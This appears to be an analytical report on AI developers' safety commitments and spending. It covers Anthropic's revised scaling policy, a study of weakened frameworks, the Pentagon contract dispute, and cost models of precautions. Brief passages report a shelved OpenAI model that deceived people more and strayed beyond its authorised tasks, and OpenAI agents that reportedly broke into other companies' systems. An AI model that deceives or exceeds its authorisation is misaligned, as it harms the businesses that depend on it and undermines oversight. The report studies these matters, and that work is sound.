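The timing of the removal is consistent with a wish to please the new administration, since displaying a Biden-era pledge had become awkward. That motive explains the pledge's return less well, because the administration had not softened. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, publicly criticised Anthropic's calls for regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei responded by stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement and the company's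 public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic plainly cared about its standing in Washington, but editing a web page costs almost nothing, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company was doing to make its models safe.

### Why Anthropic loosened its framework

The February 2026 change was more substantial. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place and would pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause.

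| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause training or release | No general commitment to pause, but a promise to delay if needed while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required at a later stage | Recommended for the whole industry |
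| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests were ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and uncertain results made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. Second, governments were putting competitiveness and growth first in an "anti-regulatory political climate". Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

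Only the second reason is about government, and it concerns Washington's failure to make rules. Anthropic did not claim that anyone in the administration had asked it to loosen the policy. It was also in a dispute with the Department of Defense over its contract terms at the time. If it had been changing its safety policy mainly to win favour in Washington, it would probably have given way on the contract first.

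Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research institute GovAI, that the new policy also lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections. So there is no sign here that its safety spending fell. Anthropic did withdraw a promise to give up sales in the future, and those lost sales might have become its largest safety expense.

### A broken promise?

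Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says they were meant to push companies to build safeguards faster, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never one of the main goals. The voluntary practices would become the minimum for regulation if political support for it was strong, and might be the best available if support was weak.

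Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says the case for these policies always depended heavily on turning them into regulation. He now thinks this is very unlikely, so the company has switched to informing the public about risks.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy had become harmful. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He believed the company could then meet its own security standard only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models to similar effect. This gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. TEPCO was in a similar position at Fukushima, where admitting a weakness might have meant shutting down the reactors.

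Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled its employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of the commitment to pause. Critics also argued that if the company had always meant to act only alongside its competitors, it could have written that down. A commitment does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes hard to keep.

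The documents partly support both sides. The old policy was, in its own words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and few readers would take that as a provisional plan. But it also contained an escape clause, which in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. By 2026 the commitment to pause had therefore been conditional for over a year, though the condition was in a footnote.

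Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to view it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. They value the new risk reports, particularly because these cover models that only Anthropic staff can use. They also see drawbacks. A company that breaks an explicit commitment to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report describing the risk and then goes ahead. Other developers may copy the looser promises without the reports. Anthropic also still largely assesses its own work, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

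Williams and Freund's most awkward point for Anthropic is that it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. They think that if one company can't act alone, the remedy is a rule that covers everyone. Critics of the revision made a related complaint, that the company treated political will as outside its control when its own public statements help to shape it.

Even by Karnofsky's and Hubinger's account, government had a lot of influence. A pulp mill that cuts its discharges ahead of a new permit is acting on a rule it expects. Anthropic seems to have written parts of its policy hoping for a rule, and loosened them when the rule didn't come.

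### Binding rules in California and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also report regularly to the state on catastrophic risk. Violations of the law can bring penalties of up to $1 million each.

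The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must keep a safety framework, review it at least every 12 months, record how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

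Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show that they comply in some other way. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaches until August 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect of enforcement.

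Anthropic met the new requirements with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, first published on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the California law took effect. Anthropic (2026) describes it as the company's compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that the framework's promise to explain material changes within 30 days follows the wording of the statute almost exactly. The company went slightly further than the statute by adding a list of changes, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

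The law affected substance as well as wording. The compliance document covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, two of the four kinds of risk that the EU code singles out. Neither is a formal category in the voluntary policy. However, Anthropic still decides where to set the thresholds that the law requires. When it revised the compliance document in July 2026, it changed one threshold to match its latest voluntary policy.

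This kind of law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that must follow its own framework takes a legal risk with every firm commitment it includes, so a cautious lawyer will suggest "may" instead of "will". Developers can also lower their commitments to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, the interval in the EU code, saying it was aligning with "regulatory obligations".

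### What developers changed without saying so

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from all 12 developers that had published one, then compared 12 pairs of successive versions, from seven of those developers, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

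Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and in 75% of cases they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Developers were loosening old promises while making new ones, and whether that was an improvement overall depends on which promises they loosened and which they added.

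Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. The other four were xAI's, and it published none. Readers of the eight accounts could not have identified 64% of the material changes in those revisions. The accounts never mentioned 30% of the material changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the general topic but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. Readers could not have identified 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

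These figures exclude five small revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. It published no such copy for its largest revision, version 3.0. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but its explanation omitted 58 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes moved its promises about security audits into the compliance document and made them less specific.

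If binding rules made developers more careful with their promises, the revisions published after SB 53 took effect should look different:

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions compared | 6 | 6 |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Material changes that the company's account did not identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row covers only the revisions with an account, three before 2026 and five after. Chance could explain the change in each percentage. The number of new commitments more than doubled, though Meta supplied 57 of the 121. Naver, a South Korean company, supplied another nine, but some of these may have been in its first framework, which is now publicly available only as an English summary. Laws that require companies to publish frameworks seem to have made the frameworks longer without making companies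 more likely to keep the promises already in them.

xAI's revisions are a small example of behaviour around a deadline. It published a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, in which it strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. Six months later it weakened 24, strengthened 10 and added 10. In the later version it dropped a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test, and adopted general criteria in language close to the EU code's. The nursing homes that added staff for an inspection and sent them home afterwards behaved in much the same way, but this is one company and one deadline.

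### How far to trust the count

Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, first compared the texts and classified all 710 commitments. Zhu individually checked 244 of those decisions, including the least certain ones. Claude then coded the whole set three more times, and Zhu reviewed every commitment on which any of these runs disagreed with the earlier result. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. The models worked from rules Zhu wrote, and no other person coded the texts independently.

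The two other models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of that disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, although models from one family may share the same mistakes.

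Some of Zhu's rules also affect the 75%. A change that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weaker, and leaving out these mixed cases lowers the figure to 70%. Anthropic's own model did the coding, and leaving out the company's revisions lowers the figure to 67%.

The small number of revisions is a bigger problem for the comparison over time. A company decides on dozens of changes at once, so the 300 changes amount to only 12 revisions, and one unusual revision can shift the average for a whole period. With six revisions on each side of January 2026, Zhu could have missed a fairly large effect of the law, and makes no causal claim about it. The study also covers only documents, as do the scores that other researchers have given to frameworks.

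### Competition or government?

Many observers blame competition for the loosening of safety commitments. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which one company relaxes its promises so that it can keep up, development speeds up, and its rivals then have more reason to relax theirs. A pause would have been very expensive. Around the time it revised its commitments, Anthropic was gaining more than a million users a day and had just raised $30 billion, while OpenAI had raised $110 billion.

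Competition and government are hard to separate here, because a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive cost of being careful. We can add this cost to the earlier model. If *K* is the business a developer loses to rivals that don't take the same precaution, the precaution is worth

*dL + V − c − K*

Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs a developer $0.2 billion a year and saves it $0.5 billion in expected losses from accidents. If the developer adopts it alone, customers worth $2 billion a year (*K*) move to faster rivals, and the developer is $1.7 billion worse off unless the authorities offer something in return. If the law makes every developer adopt it, *K* falls to zero and the developer gains $0.3 billion. The danger is the same in both cases. A developer that drops the safeguard because it no longer expects a law can truthfully blame either its competitors or the government.

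The timing favours competition over the change in US policy as the explanation for weaker commitments. Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, when Biden was still president and the election was three weeks away. It weakened 47 commitments and strengthened 10, and replaced the original commitment to pause with a softer one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". The change in US policy can't have caused that revision, unless Anthropic was anticipating the election result. Naver, which has much less reason to care about American politics, also weakened 11 commitments and strengthened only 4.

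The wording of the frameworks also supports this. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. With Anthropic's escape clause, that makes three leading developers whose promises explicitly depend on what competitors do.

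One change fits the shift in federal policy better. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In April 2025, three months after Trump took office, it reduced this promise to an option to use outside evaluators, and did not include the reduction in its 12-item list of changes. A company gains less from promising access when the government has stopped asking for it. But outside testing also takes time before a release, so competition could explain this change as well.

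A better test may already be under way, because Washington has changed course again. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that after the export controls of June 2026, a member of Anthropic's team went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The accord on internal teams and outside auditors followed in September, and competition has not eased. Firmer frameworks in the next round would more likely reflect government pressure, and further loosening would more likely reflect competition. But the government has kept its evaluation framework secret, which weakens the test because outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is following it.

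Anthropic's new policy allows a cleaner test of whether competition kept the company from slowing down. The company has promised that if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competition was the obstacle, Anthropic should slow down when it is ahead and lacks that argument, even if no government asks. Internal records, such as a draft of version 3.0 from before January 2025 or a memo comparing the cost of a pause with a rival's release date, would show more about the motive than the published explanations can.

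## Have AI developers paid for safety that no authority required?

A decision to give up sales, computing power or a contract is stronger evidence of a developer's motives than a safety framework, which costs little to write. Developers have made several such decisions since 2025, usually without an order from any authority, though one was often watching. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government punished the company for keeping limits on its models.

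### Safeguards after an inconclusive test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's framework required these AI Safety Level 3 safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

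A developer can't safely ask a novice to build a weapon with the model's help, so it uses substitute tests. Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses. Experts who probed it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. But making such a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, and a model that helps with one step may not enable a novice to finish. Anthropic said it might remove the new safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

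The main safeguard was a set of smaller AI models that read conversations as they happen and block information useful for biological weapons. These filters sometimes block legitimate questions and require extra computing, which Anthropic called "moderate" without giving a price. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an earlier research version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse another 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters, limited how much data could leave its network and required two people to authorise some actions.

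The US government had no binding rules for such models in May 2025. The European Union's rules would apply from August, so Anthropic may have been preparing for them. Its stated reasons were that it wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them and that it expected to improve them with practice.

The best evidence that the tests mattered is that Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older, lighter safeguards because its results had improved only modestly. Both models had the same owner and faced the same governments, but the company spent more on safeguards for the one that looked more dangerous, as we would expect if it were following measured risk.

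Anthropic was also keeping a public promise, and it would have drawn criticism if it had released Opus 4 without the safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the same month, criticized the company over another promise. In 2023, Anthropic had undertaken to define the next level of safeguards before it reached this one, and it had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy. So Anthropic paid for the safeguards it had already designed, but it had dropped a promise that would have committed it to more.

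### A cancelled release and a weaker hacker

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

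OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales by holding back a model that strayed from its instructions, but it has not said how much those sales were worth. The delay was fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, but releasing it would have been awkward for the company in Washington. News of the decision came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI signed the White House accord, and its AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems.

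It would also have annoyed customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to do only what it's told, so a model that fails this test is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that its tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the company would accept a similar loss to prevent harm its customers would never notice.

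Moonshot, the Chinese developer, sacrificed some of its model's ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Some of the lost ability would have helped customers, because people who repair software need to find the same flaws that attackers do.

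Moonshot later published the model's weights, which makes removing material from the training data more valuable. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters later or close an attacker's account, but anyone can run a published model without the filters. A skilled attacker might still retrain the model to restore the missing ability.

China's chatbot permit has no pass mark for hacking ability. But China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on AI a week before Moonshot's release, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot had probably trained the model by then, but it may have expected similar controls. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers.

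The sacrifice was also limited, because the new model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one, which had scored 33% on the same test. The 9.5-point cut shows that Moonshot was willing to give up some performance, but not that it had decided how much hacking ability was safe to publish.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told officials to put the right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court record, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

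President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It also ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader than the two bans in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. If so, the Pentagon objected to the terms, not the quality of the model.

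Unlike the safeguards on Opus 4, neither ban came from a test result. The limit on autonomous weapons may partly reflect doubts about how reliably a model can choose targets. The limit on surveillance is not about model failure, since a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic seems to have acted on a judgment about what governments should do with AI, which is closer to conviction than to measured risk.

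#### What the refusal cost

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of its revenue in the year to September 2026 would have been only about $350 million. The indirect cost could be much larger, because defence contractors may have to stop using Claude in their military work, and other customers may worry about buying from a company the government distrusts. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars of business and suffered damage to its reputation. Anthropic made this estimate while suing the government, and no court has confirmed it.

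In the earlier model, *V* was the value of what the authorities give in return for a precaution, and here it was negative. A company that cared mainly about its standing with the government would have accepted the new term, as long as its other customers and staff tolerated it.

Anthropic may not have expected to lose so much by refusing. It could reasonably have doubted that the Pentagon would use a label meant for foreign enemies in a contract dispute with an American company. But it kept both limits after the consequences became clear, which is stronger evidence of commitment than the first refusal. However, giving way later would have weakened its court cases and embarrassed it in front of employees and customers who had supported it.

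The refusal may also have brought in business. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* presents the company's focus on safety as a commercial advantage, and Anthropic's consumer business was growing very fast at the time. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. It later amended the agreement and said that its models could not be used for domestic surveillance, but sceptics cited by the Center for AI Safety say the vague wording may still allow it. Two developers with similar technology therefore responded differently to the same customer, as the neighbouring factories did to a voluntary programme. Neither the government's demand nor the danger of the technology can fully explain the difference.

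#### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court:

| | Defence procurement law | Federal supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
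| Position in late November | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The appeals court, however, found no connection between the order it was reviewing and Anthropic's public statements about AI safety. It attributed the order to the refused contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

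The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model, could in theory supply updates, and had built a model that sometimes refused the government's requests. Anthropic had since fixed those refusals. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that trains its model to refuse some military tasks therefore has to consider that it might lose a contract because of those refusals.

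In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

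### What developers spend

No leading developer regularly publishes its total safety spending. The closest thing to a public budget came in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI made this promise about two weeks before it signed the White House commitments, which set no such figure.

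OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power. The promise was for 20% of the 2023 amount, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the share would have shrunk as the company grew. A tenfold increase in computing power would have reduced it to 2% of the total.

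Other published figures cover only part of the effort. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Papers are a poor measure of spending, because companies keep some work secret and one paper may cost a hundred times as much as another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had already left his research job there, estimated to *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked at the company on the safety of very advanced AI remained.

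Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), which covers the company's share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Coverage of the filing has not included a figure for how much of this went to safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment, but that is for studying how AI affects the economy and society.

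Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its prospectus, so the 100 or more it moved to safety projects under its November decisions were about 2% of its staff. That share does not include people already working on safety.

The accompanying delay to Anthropic's next model may have cost far more. The company's revenue rose 45% in one quarter, to $16.8 billion. If all of that growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay postponed it by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion a quarter at the recent level. The true cost is probably lower, because customers keep signing up for existing models. Still, a short delay could cost more than any safety programme for which a developer has published the cost.

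A company has reason to describe these costs differently to different audiences, since investors may not want to hear that it will give up profits, while customers and regulators may like the idea. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed the Pentagon dispute among the threats to its business. Anthropic's founders also kept a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they can accept a costly delay even if other shareholders object. This matters because pressure for short-term profits seems to have made workplaces less safe in other industries.

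A full safety budget would be hard to calculate. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two companies doing the same work could report very different levels of safety spending.

### How safety staff get a budget

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build or manage AI products. "Responsible AI" in these studies covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research.

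More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give safety work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams lacked people and time, and managers often resisted precautions that would cost money or delay a launch. Staff who wanted more support could cite the company's reputation, long-term profit and customer demand, among other reasons. Existing and expected regulation was a particularly powerful argument, especially in companies that already had strong legal departments. Some companies hired specialists and wrote internal rules before a law took effect.

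This fits the relations explanation, but staff may be using regulation to win money for work they want to do for other reasons. If the threat of regulation disappeared, an engineer worried about a biased medical model would still be worried but might not get the budget.

Regulation also seems to affect which problems get attention. Privacy came first in all four studies that asked staff to rank their concerns. Deng and colleagues connect this with the privacy laws that companies already have to obey. Privacy may be a serious risk in its own right, but it is unlikely to be the most serious one in every AI product.

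The review also found signs of symbolic compliance. Some staff feared that documents and checks were becoming box-ticking exercises because nobody had time to act on them. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the European Union who work with data for AI systems. The interviewees described a similar tendency to address data quality in response to audits instead of preventing problems earlier.

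Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Few looked at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety staff may have more influence than they do elsewhere. The finding about budgets is therefore probably more reliable for banks and large software companies than for frontier developers.

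### When the market pays for safety

Business customers, like regulators, can make safety profitable for AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the agency and the developer can pay for extra safety training.

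In the model, an agency's cost per sale is

*a + b/nᵝ*

where *n* is the amount of useful safety training, *b* is how much the remaining accidents cost and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. The constant *a* covers everything else. Like the Gordon–Loeb rule for computer security, this assumes that each extra dollar prevents fewer accidents than the one before. If *β* is 1, the amount of training an agency wants rises with the square root of *b*. Fines that made accidents four times as expensive would therefore double it.

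Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but much of that advantage disappears if they all improve. But competition can also reduce total safety spending, because it leaves each agency with less profit to protect.

An AI developer may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. In an invented example, $10 million of safety training would save ten agencies $2 million each, or $20 million in total. If the developer can recover only 40% of that through higher fees, it would get back $8 million and lose $2 million. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates its own fee, so nobody arranges it. A minimum safety standard can solve this problem, though a very strict one might drive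 the developer out of the market.

Competition encourages precautions that protect paying customers, such as keeping an AI agent within its authorised tasks. It discourages precautions that mostly benefit strangers, because a company that pays for them has higher costs than its rivals and nothing extra to sell. This is why Tsoy's result only seems to contradict the evidence that competition has weakened AI safety commitments. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, so its encouraging results don't apply to biological weapons. Tsoy also assumes that companies know how quickly accidents fall as training increases, which developers don't know for the most serious dangers.

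### How closely spending can follow an uncertain risk

The tests behind these decisions differ a lot in what they can show. Hacking tests measure a model's hacking ability fairly directly, and tests of AI agents can show when an agent leaves its assigned task. Biology tests measure only some of the skills an attacker would need. Even a perfect test of ability wouldn't show how many people would try to misuse the model.

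An uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a cheap precaution. Let *q* be the chance that a model really has a dangerous ability, *L* the loss to expect if it does and the developer takes no precaution, and *e* the share of that loss a precaution costing *c* would prevent. The precaution is worth its cost if

*q > c/(eL)*

Suppose that *L* is $10 billion and that tests can only place *q* somewhere between 10% and 60%. The numbers are invented:

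| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth its cost if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on conversations | $50 million | 50% | 1% |
| A long delay | $2 billion | 80% | 25% |

The filters are worth buying at any estimate in the range, so the developer doesn't need a better test first. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was probably of this kind. The delay is worthwhile at 60% but not at 10%, so whether to delay depends on whose estimate the company believes. Competitors, investors and governments then have much more influence, and managers who want to release the model can find a respectable reason to choose a low estimate.

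The company's share of the loss matters as much as the uncertainty. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, the filters are worth buying only when *q* is above 10%, the bottom of the range, and the delay would not be worth its cost even if the model were definitely dangerous.

Measured risk can therefore explain moderate spending on safeguards even when the tests are inconclusive, but it can't settle whether to accept a very expensive delay. Better tests would help with that decision. Suppose the true chance in the example were equally likely to be 10% or 60%. A developer that counted the whole loss would choose the delay, for an expected benefit of $0.8 billion. If a test could first show which figure was right, the developer would delay only if the chance was 60%, and the expected benefit would rise to $1.4 billion. The test would be worth up to $0.6 billion,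 so a developer that really follows measured risk should be willing to spend heavily on measuring it.
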